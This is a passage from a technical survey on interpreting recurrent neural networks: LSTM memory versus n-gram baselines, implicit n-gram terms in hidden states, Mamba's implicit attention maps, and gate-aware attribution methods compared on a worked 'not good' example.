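- **Beyond 20 characters:** the 20-character model stayed at a roughly constant level, which reflects how often a closing brace is likely when its partner is out of view.
- **Up to about 60 characters:** the LSTM gained a large advantage over that level.
- **Beyond about 60 characters:** the advantage slowly shrank.

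The shortest distances act as a control. The LSTM's advantage appears where the opening brace is outside the n-gram model's window. If the LSTM simply predicted closing braces more readily everywhere, it would also have a large advantage at the shortest distances, where the opening brace is still inside the window. This pattern is much stronger evidence of long memory than the difference in overall loss.

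The LSTM may instead have stored how far the previous line was indented. Programmers usually indent the contents of a block, so the closing brace starts further left than the line before it. When that line is longer than 20 characters, its indentation is outside the n-gram model's window, so storing it could also give the LSTM an advantage. The LSTM's shrinking advantage in longer blocks fits memory of the opening brace better, because the previous line is just as close in a long block as in a short one. But long blocks also differ from short ones in other ways, such as more often being whole functions.

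Karpathy and colleagues attribute the decline to the difficulty of keeping track over long distances. The 100-character limit on error signals in training may also have contributed, as may drift in the stored value. In *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks to Extract Automata and Explain Predictions* (2022), an LSTM trained on balanced parentheses stored the number of open parentheses mainly in its hidden state and less clearly in its memory. Its gates were not saturated, and the stored values visibly drifted. A modified LSTM that moves between a small number of learned states kept the count cleanly in its memory. The task was artificial, so this shows only that such drift can happen.

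### From short to long dependencies during training

The feed-forward baseline was useful for following the LSTM as it learned. Over the first three passes through the training text, Karpathy and colleagues repeatedly compared the LSTM's predictions with those of feed-forward networks that saw one, two, three or four characters. They measured the difference between two sets of probabilities with the symmetric Kullback-Leibler divergence,

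$$D(P,Q) = \sum_x p_x \ln\frac{p_x}{q_x} + \sum_x q_x \ln\frac{q_x}{p_x}$$

where $p_x$ and $q_x$ are the probabilities that the two models give to character $x$. The divergence is zero when the models agree completely.

At first, the LSTM's predictions most resembled those of the one-character network, then those of the two-character, three-character and finally four-character networks. Karpathy and colleagues conclude that an LSTM learns short dependencies first and builds up to longer ones. They suggest that this may explain why reversing the source sentence improved an LSTM's machine translations. The reversal puts the first words of the source next to the first words of the translation, which gives the network some short dependencies to start from.

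### What kinds of error remain

Karpathy and colleagues also studied what an LSTM still gets wrong on *War and Peace*. They counted a character as an error if the network had given it a probability below 0.5. By this standard, their best LSTM made 140,000 errors on 330,000 test characters, or 42%. This count can include characters that were the network's top guess. At the start of a word, for example, the correct letter might be its first choice with a probability of only 0.3, so the top guess may have been wrong less than 42% of the time.

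They then sorted the errors by applying a series of "oracles", each of which removes every error of one kind. The order matters because an error that fits two kinds is removed by whichever of the two oracles comes first.

| Oracle, in order | Errors it removes | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|
| Short n-gram | Any of nine n-gram models, with 1 to 9 characters, gives the correct character more than 0.5 | 18% |
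| Recent memory | The word has already appeared in the last 5,000 characters or fewer | 6% |
| Rare words | The word occurs at most five times in the training text | 9% |
| Word starts | The character follows a space, quotation mark or line break | 37% |
| Punctuation and the rest | Everything else | 30% |

The 18% is surprising for a network whose strength is supposed to be long memory. A simple count of recent characters would have fixed about 25,000 of its errors, so the LSTM does not fully use even the last nine characters. The figure is an upper estimate because the oracle picks whichever of the nine n-gram models succeeded in hindsight, which a real system could not do.

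The recent-memory errors show a different weakness. In a sentence such as "Jon yelled at Mary but Mary couldn't hear him", an LSTM that failed to predict the letters of the first "Mary" almost always failed in nearly the same way on the second, only two words later. The same kind of network can keep track of a quotation for 230 characters, so it can hold a value for much longer than this task requires. But a single number can record whether the text is inside a quotation, while repeating an unfamiliar name requires storing a sequence of letters and detecting when to use it again.

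To see how model size affects errors, Karpathy and colleagues ran the same analysis on their best LSTM from the smallest size class, which had about 50,000 parameters. It made 184,000 errors, an error rate of 56%. The large network, with 26 times as many parameters, made 44,000 fewer errors. Short n-gram errors accounted for 36,000 of that reduction, or 81% by their figures. Errors with no clear pattern accounted for another 5,000, and the remaining 3,000 were spread over the other kinds.

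Their conclusion that scaling up "almost entirely eliminates errors in the n-gram category" is too strong. The small network must have made about 61,000 such errors and the large one still made about 25,000, so scaling up removed roughly 60% of them. Their analysis supports the narrower claim that nearly all of the improvement was in this category.

### Two different gains

The abstract of the 2015 paper attributes the LSTM's improvements to long-range structure, but in the error breakdown, most of the gain from a larger LSTM comes from better use of the last nine characters. These findings are compatible because the first compares an LSTM with an n-gram model, while the second compares a large LSTM with a small one. A small LSTM may already track line length and quotations, since each needs few cells. Extra capacity would then go mostly into learning more words and spellings.

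A character's frequency also limits how much predicting it better can reduce the total number of errors. With one line break every 70 characters, the test text contains about 4,700 of them, so predicting every one correctly would remove at most 3% of the large network's errors. An ability that depends on long memory can therefore be real but have little effect on the total. For the same reason, the list of characters on which the LSTM has its largest advantage does not show how much of its lower overall loss comes from long-range structure. That would require weighting each character by its frequency, which the paper does not do.

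The breakdown also has no category for structure such as line breaks and brackets, and it covers only the novel, where such structure is sparse. Karpathy and colleagues took the result as some evidence that progress might need new architectures and not just larger networks, but a comparison of two network sizes on a single novel is weak support for that.

### The comparison does not pick out cells

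In their 2015 paper, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei compared recurrent networks with n-gram models and also searched for readable cells. In a widely used survey, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues merge these two analyses, crediting the paper with "a visualization technique based on finite horizon n-grams that discriminates interpretable cells" in LSTM and GRU networks.

The description is wrong about how the cells were found and which type of network they came from. Karpathy and colleagues found the cells by colouring text according to cell values. They compared the n-gram models with the network's predictions but did not use them to select or display any cells. The cells they displayed came from LSTMs, while the GRU appears in their analysis of gate saturation and in the comparison of losses.

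Three later surveys do not repeat the mistake. Shahroudnejad (2021), in *A Survey on Understanding, Visualizations, and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks*, correctly describes the method as showing a single hidden unit's value as a heatmap over the text. Braşoveanu and Andonie (2022), in *Visualizing and Explaining Language Models*, mention interpretable activations and saturation plots. *A Review of Multimodal Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists the paper among feature-based explanations and does not mention n-grams there.

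A method that used n-grams to identify interpretable cells would reduce the need to search hundreds of coloured texts by eye. The actual comparison shows what the whole network can do, such as predict closing braces 60 characters after the opening ones, but not which cells are responsible. The paper notes that the line-length cell seems well suited to predicting line breaks, but the network's advantage on line breaks would look the same if those predictions depended on many cells.

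Koppula, Sim and Chin (2018), in *Understanding Recurrent Neural State Using Memory Signatures*, trained decoders to recover earlier characters from the recurrent state and used them to show how the memory of recurrent language models differs from that of n-gram models. This method shows which parts of the past are still present in the state, although the network may not use everything a decoder can recover. *Implicit N-grams Induced by Recurrence* (2022) instead derives n-gram terms from the network's equations.

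## N-grams inside the hidden state

In *Implicit N-grams Induced by Recurrence*, Xiaobing Sun and Wei Lu find n-grams inside the recurrent network itself, rather than in a separate model like those compared above. They show that the network's hidden state is approximately a sum of vectors, one for each n-gram that ends at the current word. After "not very good", the sum has three terms, for "good", "very good" and "not very good".

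### From the update rule to a sum

Any recurrent update has the form $h_t = f(x_t, h_{t-1})$. Hold the current word fixed, and $f$ becomes a function of the previous state alone. Near a previous state of zero, a Taylor expansion replaces this curved function with its value at zero, plus its slope times the distance from zero, plus a remainder:

$$h_t = g(x_t) + A(x_t)\,h_{t-1} + \text{remainder}$$

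The vector $g(x_t) = f(x_t, 0)$ is the state the network would reach if it read the current word with a previous state of zero. It is different from the candidate $g_t$ in the LSTM equations. The matrix $A(x_t)$ contains the derivatives of $f$ with respect to the previous state, evaluated at zero. It describes how each coordinate of the old state affects each coordinate of the new one when the network reads this word. Both $g(x_t)$ and $A(x_t)$ depend only on the current word.

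When the previous state is small, the remainder is much smaller still, and dropping it gives

$$h_t \approx g(x_t) + A(x_t)\,h_{t-1}$$

The same formula holds for $h_{t-1}$, so it can be substituted into itself until the first word. For three words and a starting state of zero, the result is

$$h_3 \approx g(x_3) + A(x_3)\,g(x_2) + A(x_3)A(x_2)\,g(x_1)$$

and in general

$$h_t \approx \sum_{i=1}^{t} v_{i:t} \qquad v_{i:t} = A(x_t)A(x_{t-1})\cdots A(x_{i+1})\,g(x_i)$$

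Each term starts with the vector of the n-gram's first word and multiplies it by one matrix for every later word. The order of matrix multiplication matters, so "not good" and "good not" have different terms. One term always extends back to the first word of the text, so the n-grams have no fixed maximum length. The sum includes only n-grams that end at the current word, so at the twentieth word it has 20 terms, although the text so far contains 210 n-grams.

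The term for "not good" is $A(\text{good})\,g(\text{not})$, the contribution of "not" after "good" has acted on it. The hidden state after the phrase is this term plus $g(\text{good})$, the term for "good" alone.

### How "not good" becomes negative

Suppose a network has two coordinates, where the first represents sentiment and the second is a flag that the word "not" switches on. The numbers are invented:

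$$g(\text{not}) = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix} \qquad g(\text{good}) = \begin{pmatrix}0.8\\0\end{pmatrix} \qquad g(\text{bad}) = \begin{pmatrix}-0.8\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

$$A(\text{good}) = \begin{pmatrix}0.5 & -1.4\\0 & 0.5\end{pmatrix} \qquad A(\text{bad}) = \begin{pmatrix}0.5 & 1.4\\0 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

The word "not" has no sentiment of its own here. The entry −1.4 turns the flag into negative sentiment when "good" follows, and the entry 1.4 turns it into positive sentiment when "bad" follows.

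| Phrase | Term for the adjective | Term for both words | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| not good | (0.8, 0) | (−1.4, 0.5) | (−0.6, 0.5) |
| not bad | (−0.8, 0) | (1.4, 0.5) | (0.6, 0.5) |

In both "not good" and "not bad", the two-word term outweighs the adjective's score and gives the phrase the opposite sign. A model that gave every word one fixed score could not do this, because "not" would need a score below −0.8 to make "not good" negative and above 0.8 to make "not bad" positive.

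Words between "not" and "good" can weaken the negation. Let "a" have $g(\text{a}) = (0, 0)$ and a matrix that multiplies both coordinates by 0.9. Then the sentiment of "not a good" is 0.8 − 0.9 × 1.4 = −0.46. If the matrix multiplied by 0.5 instead, the sentiment would be 0.8 − 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.1, and the phrase would count as slightly positive.

### What the gates contribute

The formulas for $g$ and $A$ follow from each network's update rule. For the Elman network they are

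$$g(x) = \tanh(Wx + b) \qquad A(x) = \mathrm{diag}\left(1 - g(x)^2\right) U$$

where diag places a vector on the diagonal of a matrix, and the square applies to each coordinate. The factor $1 - g(x)^2$ is never negative, so a word can shrink the rows of $U$ but cannot change the sign of any entry. The example above needs −1.4 for "good" and 1.4 for "bad" in the same position, which a two-cell Elman network cannot provide. A larger one could use two cells that respond to the flag in opposite ways, with each adjective suppressing one of them, but this costs extra cells.

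For the GRU, let $z$, $r$ and $n$ be the update gate, reset gate and candidate that the current word produces with an empty memory. In the notation used for the GRU earlier, which swaps $z$ and $1-z$ relative to Sun and Lu's,

$$g(x) = z \odot n$$
$$A(x) = \mathrm{diag}(1-z) + \mathrm{diag}\left(n \odot z \odot (1-z)\right)U_z + \mathrm{diag}\left(z \odot (1-n^2)\right)U_h\,\mathrm{diag}(r)$$

The first part of $A$ is the share of the old state that the cell keeps. The part with $U_h$ is the old state's effect on the candidate, and it has the same restriction on signs as the Elman matrix. The part with $U_z$ is the old state's effect on the update gate. This part contains $n$, which can be positive for "good" and negative for "bad", so the same entry of $U_z$ can push the sentiment in opposite directions for the two words.

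An LSTM passes on two vectors, so the expansion treats $c$ and $h$ as one long state. With $\tilde{c}$ for the candidate that the current word produces with an empty memory, the memory half is

$$c_t \approx i \odot \tilde{c} + f \odot c_{t-1} + D(x_t)\,h_{t-1}$$
$$D(x) = \mathrm{diag}\left(\tilde{c} \odot i \odot (1-i)\right)U_i + \mathrm{diag}\left(i \odot (1-\tilde{c}^2)\right)U_g$$

The hidden-state half has a similar form but includes the output gate. The candidate $\tilde{c}$ also lets a word change signs here. The forget gate scales an n-gram's term in the memory as it does any stored value, but the expansion uses the value the gate would take with an empty memory. In the real network, $h_{t-1}$ also changes the forget gate's value. The expansion drops that effect because it multiplies $c_{t-1}$, giving a product of two small quantities.

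### Negation in trained networks

To test whether the terms behave as in the example, Sun and Lu trained networks on SST-2, a dataset of 98,794 positive and negative phrases and sentences from film reviews. They selected 73 positive and 47 negative adjectives from the vocabulary. For each adjective, they computed its own term and the two-word term for "not" followed by that adjective, and multiplied each term by the weights of the network's final layer to get a sentiment score.

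In the GRU and the LSTM, "not" generally reversed the score for both positive and negative adjectives. Sun and Lu also trained simplified networks that compute only $g(x_t) + A(x_t)h_{t-1}$, with no remainder. The simplified GRU and LSTM also learned negation, while the simplified Elman network failed on negative adjectives such as "bad".

They attribute this failure to the limited expressive power of the Elman matrix. Another of their models supports a more specific explanation, that the matrix cannot change signs. This model uses $A(x) = 0.25\,\mathrm{diag}(\tanh(Wx))\,M + 0.5\,I$, where $M$ is learned and $I$ is the identity matrix. The factor $\tanh(Wx)$ can be negative, and the model handled negated negative adjectives better than the simplified Elman network. But it also keeps half of the old state at every step, so the sign change may not be the only reason for the improvement.

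A transformer also struggled with negated negative adjectives, but the scoring method favours the recurrent networks. The transformer has no separate two-word term, so Sun and Lu scored its representation of the whole phrase. For the GRU, they scored the two-word term without the adjective's own contribution, which has the opposite sign. In the invented example, leaving out that contribution changes the score from −0.6 to −1.4.

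The results for intensification are weaker. Sun and Lu trained on reviews with five grades of sentiment and checked whether "very" made an adjective's score more extreme. At first all the models did much worse on this than on negation, possibly because "very" appeared only 1,729 times in the training data, compared with 4,601 times for "not". They then trained the simplified networks to predict from the average over all positions instead of the last one, which exposes more n-grams directly to the label. After that, "very" usually strengthened an adjective and "not" weakened it.

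The scores can differ from a reader's intuition. In one sentence, the simplified GRU gave "never" a strongly negative score and "loses" a strongly positive one. Film reviews may use "loses" mainly in praise, such as "never loses its charm". If so, the positive score would be faithful to the network even though it seems implausible to a reader.

### N-gram terms as encoders

The simplified networks can also serve as encoders. The table compares them with ordinary GRUs and LSTMs and with networks that use only the longest term, $v_{1:t}$. The results are accuracy in per cent for the three classification datasets (higher is better) and perplexity for the two language modelling datasets (lower is better).

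| Test set | GRU | All n-gram terms | Longest term | LSTM | All n-gram terms | Longest term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, short review texts | 84.9 | 85.3 | 85.0 | 84.4 | 85.4 | 84.9 |
| AG-news, news topics | 91.6 | 91.3 | 84.4 | 91.5 | 91.3 | 86.5 |
| IMDB, long reviews | 87.2 | 89.6 | 50.2 | 88.7 | 89.2 | 50.2 |
| Penn Treebank | 110.1 | 111.1 | 138.8 | 109.8 | 113.2 | 117.0 |
| WikiText-2 | 136.8 | 140.2 | 160.0 | 140.4 | 142.5 | 145.7 |

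The longest term alone is enough for short texts but does no better than chance on IMDB, where reviews run to 437 words. The sum of all terms matches or beats the ordinary networks in sentiment analysis and comes close in language modelling. The gap is wider in relation classification, the task of identifying the relation between two marked nouns, where the simplified LSTM scored 56.2 out of 100 and the ordinary one 61.3. The simplified Elman network reached 80.8% on SST-2, against 79.7% for the ordinary one, but failed to train on AG-news and IMDB.

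These results show that a network made only of n-gram terms can do the tasks well. They are weaker evidence about ordinary GRUs and LSTMs, because Sun and Lu trained the simplified networks from scratch, and two networks can reach the same accuracy in different ways. On IMDB, the simplified GRU also beats the ordinary one by more than two points. The negation scores are more direct evidence, since Sun and Lu computed some of them from the ordinary networks' weights. But these scores describe a network only to the extent that the dropped remainder is small.

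### How large the remainder is

Sun and Lu measured the remainder on the SST-2 test set. At each word, they computed the next state from the ordinary network's true previous state, once with the full update and once with the approximation, and divided the length of the difference by the length of the true state. The average error was 26.2% for the Elman network, 21.7% for the GRU and 46.6% for the LSTM. A stronger penalty on large weights in training reduced the errors to 17.1%, 15.1% and 33.3%. They also constrained the recurrent weight matrices of their sentiment networks in training, so an unconstrained network may deviate further.

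These are errors for a single step, and the full sum over n-grams applies the approximation at every word. If $e_t$ is the gap between the true state and the sum, and the remainder at step $t$ is $\rho_t$, then

$$e_t = \rho_t + A(x_t)\,e_{t-1}$$

The matrices that carry the n-gram terms forward therefore carry the errors too. Suppose each step adds an error of 20% of the state's length, and $A$ multiplies old errors by 0.9. If the errors all point in the same direction, they build up to 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2, twice the length of the state. In practice they will partly cancel, but Sun and Lu accept that the accumulated error can be large, especially in the LSTM. The gates contribute to this accumulation. *Gating creates slow modes and controls phase-space complexity in GRUs and LSTMs* examines the same kind of derivative matrices in randomly initialised networks and finds that the GRU's update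 gate and the LSTM's forget gate create slow modes, which are patterns in the state that fade only gradually. Errors in those patterns will fade gradually too.

Another problem arises when the old state saturates a gate. Suppose a GRU cell's update gate would be 0.5 with an empty memory, and the flag from "not" adds −4 to the gate's input. The real gate falls to 0.02, so the cell writes almost nothing of "good". The straight-line approximation gives 0.5 − 0.25 × 4 = −0.5, which is impossible for a gate, and the cell appears to write "good" with its sign reversed. The two-word term would then show a reversal even though the cell only cancelled the word.

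The approximation can fail quickly, as the quote cell from the section on single cells shows. At each quotation mark, the cell's candidate is $\tanh(-10h_{t-1})$, which the expansion replaces with $-10h_{t-1}$. With a previous hidden state of −0.76, the new memory should be 1, but the approximation gives 7.6. If that result feeds into the next quotation mark, the approximation gives −76 instead of −1. The expansion is a poor fit for cells that store a clean on-or-off value, even though such cells are easy to read from a coloured text.

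### Linear recurrences have no remainder

The approximation is necessary because the old state passes through tanh and σ. Mamba, a recurrent design that Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, avoids this. For one channel, meaning one coordinate of the layer's input, its recurrence is

$$h_t = A_t\,h_{t-1} + B_t\,x_t \qquad y_t = C_t\,h_t$$

The layer computes the diagonal matrix $A_t$ and the vectors $B_t$ and $C_t$ from the current input and never from $h_{t-1}$. The update is already a straight line in the old state, so the remainder is zero however large the state is. Unrolling gives exactly

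$$y_i = \sum_{j=1}^{i} \alpha_{i,j}\,x_j \qquad \alpha_{i,j} = C_i\,A_i A_{i-1}\cdots A_{j+1}\,B_j$$

Here $B_j$ sets how strongly position $j$ writes to the state, the product of the $A$ matrices sets how much of that write remains at position $i$, and $C_i$ sets how the layer reads it out. The product of the $A$ matrices is the product of forget gates that Young uses in *WriteSAE*.

*The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (Ali, Zimerman and Wolf, 2024) arranges the numbers $\alpha_{i,j}$ in a matrix, with one row for each output position, and treats it as an implicit attention map. If a state has one coordinate, every position writes and reads with strength 1, and the decay factors at the second and third positions are 0.9 and 0.5, then the third row is 0.45, 0.5 and 1. Unlike the usual attention weights, the entries in a row need not add up to 1 and can be negative.

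In earlier designs of this family, such as S4, the matrices are the same at every step, so the map is identical for every text of the same length. Mamba's matrices depend on the input, so its maps can show something about a particular text. But Mamba has far more maps than a transformer. A small vision model of the Mamba type has 384 channels per layer, each with its own map, while a comparable transformer has 3 attention heads. Each channel's map is also a sum of one map per state coordinate. To get a single map, Ali and colleagues averaged the maps over channels and then multiplied the averages across layers.

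The unrolling also applies to the Mamba-2 layers that make up much of Nemotron 3. *Stateful Token Reduction for Long-Video Hybrid VLMs* (2026) uses it for Mamba-2 layers in models that process long videos.

The map has two limits, even though the arithmetic is exact. First, each entry corresponds to an n-gram term but shows only the term's first and last positions. In the three-position example, the third position halves the contributions of the first two, but the map doesn't show that it is the cause. A word such as "but" could change a prediction mainly by clearing the state, and the map would not attribute that change to the word. Second, the unrolling is exact only within one layer. From the second layer on, each position's input already mixes information from earlier positions, so a high weight on the position of "good" may reflect other information stored there.

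### What the maps miss in a full Mamba layer

In a complete Mamba layer, a short convolution before the recurrence mixes each position with a few preceding ones, and the nonlinear function SiLU transforms the result. After the recurrence, another gate scales the output. *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (Zimerman, Ali and Wolf, 2024) includes these parts in the attention map and derives similar maps for other recurrent designs such as RWKV and Griffin.

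They compared the recurrence-only map with the full map on an image classifier that reads an image as a sequence of patches. The test masks pixels in order of estimated relevance, from 10% to 90% of the image, and averages the classifier's accuracy. If a map is faithful, masking the most relevant pixels first should lower accuracy most. The average was 18.8% with the recurrence-only map and 12.8% with the full map. When they masked the least relevant pixels first, accuracy held up better with the full map, at 50.0% against 41.9%. They also used the maps to separate objects from their background. The full map classified 79.6% of pixels correctly, compared with 72.4% for the recurrence-only map. The convolution and the gate mattered a great deal for this, but leaving out SiLU lowered the result by only 0.3 points.

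SiLU matters more when the aim is to give each token its own share of the output. The function is $\mathrm{SiLU}(x) = x\,\sigma(x)$, so SiLU(1) is 0.73 and SiLU(2) is 1.76, more than twice as much. When two neighbouring tokens each contribute 1, there is no unique way to divide the 1.76 between them. *LaTIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) approximates the result by applying SiLU to each token's part separately. This gives a vector for token $j$'s contribution to the layer's output at position $i$, and its length is the score.

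In a Mamba-2 model with 370 million parameters and 48 layers, the average difference between the true layer output and the sum of the token vectors rose from 0.21 in the first third of the layers to 0.57 in the last third. Removing this SiLU and continuing training made the decomposition exact. Translation quality hardly changed, with a score of 83.3 against 83.4 for the original model, so this nonlinearity was not essential to the task.

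Pitorro and Treviso also tested the scores on a task where the relevant input is known. Small models learned to repeat a string of 50 tokens, so each copied token should depend mainly on its original. They measured how well the scores pick out the right positions, where 1 is perfect. Positions directly beside the original also counted as correct, because the models had learned a slightly shifted pattern. LaTIM reached 0.86 for Mamba-2, compared with 0.49 for the recurrence-only map. The difference was much smaller for the older Mamba-1, at 0.41 against 0.36.

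The researchers compared LaTIM's scores with human word alignments for German–English translation. The best single layer had an error rate between 0.44 and 0.52, depending on the model, while the recurrence-only maps had a rate of about 0.85. Combining LaTIM's scores across all layers raised its error rate to between 0.63 and 0.69. Agreement with human alignments tests plausibility more than faithfulness.

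The maps also helped examine failures. Pitorro and Treviso hid numbers in a text, each under its own name, and asked Mamba-2 for one of them. The 370-million-parameter model was right every time with one number, 57.6% of the time with two and 33.1% with four. In one failure it returned the number stored under the other name, and LaTIM's map highlighted both numbers. The recurrence-only map also highlighted several irrelevant words. In another task, the model had to find the most frequent words in a passage. One word occurred 68 times, and its first few occurrences scored much higher than the later ones, which may explain why the model counted poorly.

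## Tracing a prediction back through the gates to words and phrases

An LSTM that classifies a review makes its prediction from $h_T$, the hidden state it reaches after the last of the review's $T$ words. For each class it computes a score, $s = w \cdot h_T$, where $w$ contains the weights for that class. An attribution method divides $s$ among the words to show which raised the score and which lowered it.

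Sun and Lu's n-gram terms are one such division, but they use the gate values that each word would produce with an empty memory. Other methods avoid this source of error by using the values the gates actually took while the network read the text, but a harder problem remains.

### Dividing a product

Suppose the input gate is 0.5 and the candidate is 0.8, so their product adds 0.4 to the cell. Setting either factor to 0 would remove the whole 0.4. If we credit each factor with the amount lost when it is set to 0, the two credits sum to 0.8, twice what the cell gained.

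The gate and the value it multiplies can depend on different words. In "not good", "not" may have closed the gate while "good" supplied the value. To divide the score between the words, a method needs a rule for splitting a product between its factors, because arithmetic alone does not determine one.

### Following the state from word to word

Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, credit each word with the change in the memory at that word:

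$$s = \sum_{j=1}^{T} w \cdot \left(o_T \odot (\tanh c_j - \tanh c_{j-1})\right)$$

Neighbouring terms cancel, which leaves the final hidden state. However, this version counts a change at the third word in full even if a forget gate erases it at the fifth. Their second version first works out how much of each word's addition survives to the end:

$$e_j = f_T \odot \cdots \odot f_{j+1} \odot i_j \odot g_j$$

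The final memory is the sum of these surviving parts. The score of word $j$ is how much the output changes when its part is added to those of the earlier words, so $\tanh(e_1 + \cdots + e_j) - \tanh(e_1 + \cdots + e_{j-1})$ replaces the bracketed term in the first formula.

Murdoch and Szlam used these scores to extract phrases of one to five words from trained networks. They collected runs of words that each contributed strongly to one class, and ranked the phrases by their average contribution to that class relative to the other. They then used the phrases as a simple classifier, which returns the class of the highest-ranked phrase found in the text. The table gives its accuracy in per cent on restaurant reviews from Yelp, film reviews from SST-2 and questions about films from WikiMovies.

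| Classifier | Yelp | SST-2 | WikiMovies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original LSTM | 95.3 | 87.3 | 80.1 |
| Phrases from surviving parts | 86.5 | 76.2 | 74.3 |
| Phrases from raw changes | 81.2 | 77.4 | 69.4 |
| Phrases from gradients | 65.0 | 68.0 | 57.4 |

Accounting for the forget gates helped on Yelp, where reviews average 160 words, but not on the much shorter texts of SST-2. The extracted phrases include "worst customer service ever" and "never catches fire". The phrase list is still less accurate than the LSTM, partly because it misses context. For example, the LSTM correctly classified a negative review that contains "gets the job done" but goes on to call the film "a sleepy afternoon rental", and the phrase list misclassified it.

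Du, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition*, apply a similar idea to the hidden state in a method called REAT. If $\alpha_t$ is the share of the old state that the network keeps at word $t$, the score of that word is

$$S_t = w \cdot \left[(h_t - \alpha_t \odot h_{t-1}) \odot \alpha_{t+1} \odot \cdots \odot \alpha_T\right]$$

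The term in round brackets is what the word added, and the later factors give how much of it the network kept. For a GRU, $\alpha_t$ is exactly $1 - z_t$. For an LSTM, Du and colleagues approximate $\tanh(c)$ by $c$, which gives $\alpha_t = f_t \odot o_t / o_{t-1}$. This value can exceed 1, so it can't always be read as a share. For example, if the forget gate is 0.9 and the output gate rises from 0.1 to 0.9, $\alpha_t$ is 8.1, as if the network kept 810% of its old state.

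REAT also scores a phrase from word $q$ to word $r$:

$$S_{q:r} = w \cdot \left[(h_r - \alpha_q \odot \cdots \odot \alpha_r \odot h_{q-1}) \odot \alpha_{r+1} \odot \cdots \odot \alpha_T\right]$$

Expanding the formula shows that REAT's score for a phrase equals the sum of its word scores. Context affects the phrase score only through those word scores, since what a word adds depends on the state before it. Du and colleagues nevertheless present the phrase score as a way to see how words combine, and they criticise other methods for merely summing word scores over a phrase.

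Because of this cancellation, the word scores add up to $s$ for any values of $\alpha$, including wrong ones, so a correct total is no evidence that $s$ has been divided correctly among the words.

### Separating a phrase from its context

Contextual decomposition takes one phrase at a time and asks how much of the score comes from that phrase alone. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, split both state vectors at every step:

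$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t \qquad c_t = \beta^c_t + \gamma^c_t$$

The $\beta$ parts come only from the phrase, and the $\gamma$ parts involve at least one other word. The score of the phrase is $w \cdot \beta_T$.

To carry the split through a gate, the method first has to write the gate as a sum of contributions from its inputs. For tanh with two inputs, the contribution of the first is

$$L(y_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(y_1) + \tanh(y_1 + y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\right]$$

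A term's contribution is the average of its effect when it comes first and its effect when it comes second. The sigmoid function σ is decomposed similarly. The product of an input gate and a candidate then becomes a product of two sums, which expands into separate terms. Terms that involve only the phrase, or the phrase and a bias, go to $\beta$. Terms that mix the phrase with other words go to $\gamma$, as do products of two biases.

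The method can also measure the interaction between words. For "not good", Murdoch and colleagues subtract the scores of "not" and "good" from the score of the whole phrase. On SST-2, the interactions for negated positive phrases were clearly separate from those for negated negative phrases, which suggests that the LSTM had learned a general way of handling negation.

Their other tests show less clearly how the network makes its predictions. They looked for reviews in which a phrase covering one to two thirds of the text had the opposite label to the whole review, and measured how well each method's scores separated positive phrases from negative ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Contextual decomposition reached 0.74, the gradient method 0.61 and Murdoch and Szlam's surviving parts 0. But people supplied the phrase labels. If a network counts "favorite" in "used to be my favorite" as evidence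 for a negative review, a method that scores "favorite" as negative may be faithful to that prediction.

The split between a phrase and its interactions is also approximate. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) points out that the method can misallocate credit between them, even when the two parts add up to nearly the true state.

### Giving the value everything and the gate nothing

Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the score backwards through the network and divides it at each sum in proportion to the terms. Hao (2020), in *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs*, explains this with a person who has two jobs. If they pay £300 and £100 before tax and the total after tax is £320, the first job accounts for three quarters of it, or £240. The tax function plays the role of tanh. In symbols, if $z_j$ is the sum of inputs $z_i$ times weights $w_{ij}$, plus a bias,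 then

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i\, w_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j$$

where $R$ is relevance. In practice, a small number added to the denominator prevents division by zero.

This formula does not cover products. In *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017) proposed giving all of a product's relevance to the value and none to the gate. They reasoned that the gate has already scaled the value in the forward pass. An input gate of 0.1 makes the product small, so it receives little relevance to pass on.

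In an LSTM, the relevance of $c_t$ splits between $f_t \odot c_{t-1}$ and $i_t \odot g_t$ in proportion to their values. The share for $i_t \odot g_t$ goes entirely to the candidate $g_t$, then splits between the current word and the previous hidden state in proportion to $W_g x_t$ and $U_g h_{t-1}$.

Ding and colleagues had instead divided a product's relevance between the gate and the value in proportion to their sizes, signs included. This rule becomes unstable when the two have opposite signs. With a gate of 0.5 and a value of −0.6, the denominator is their sum, −0.1, so the gate receives −5 times the product's relevance and the value receives 6 times.

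### One cell, two words, five answers

In this example, an LSTM with a single cell reads "not good", and its final hidden state is the score for the positive class. To keep the arithmetic short, the gates depend only on their biases, so at both words the forget gate is 0.2, the input gate is 0.8 and the output gate is 1. The candidate value at "not" is 0.625. At "good", the input to the candidate's tanh is the sum of 1 from the word and −4 times the previous hidden state.

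- **"not":** $c_1 = 0.8 \times 0.625 = 0.5$ and $h_1 = \tanh(0.5) = 0.46$.
- **"good":** $g_2 = \tanh(1 - 4 \times 0.46) = -0.69$, so $c_2 = 0.2 \times 0.5 - 0.8 \times 0.69 = -0.45$ and $h_2 = -0.42$.

The phrase gets a negative score, as it should. Apart from rounding, the two word scores add up to −0.42 under every rule:

| Rule | "not" | "good" |
|---|---|---|
| Raw changes in the memory | +0.46 | −0.89 |
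| Surviving parts of the memory | +0.10 | −0.52 |
| REAT | +0.09 | −0.52 |
| Contextual decomposition | −0.75 | +0.33 |
| Relevance propagation | −1.03 | +0.61 |

The first three rules identify "good" as the word that made the phrase negative, while the last two identify "not". They differ in how they treat the candidate at "good", which was negative only because of the hidden state from "not". REAT and the two memory rules attribute everything written at "good" to "good" itself.

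Relevance propagation also starts with −0.52 for what the cell wrote at that step, but splits it between the word and the old hidden state in proportion to their contributions, 1 and −1.85. As a result, "good" receives +0.61 and "not" receives −1.13. Another +0.09 reaches "not" through the memory.

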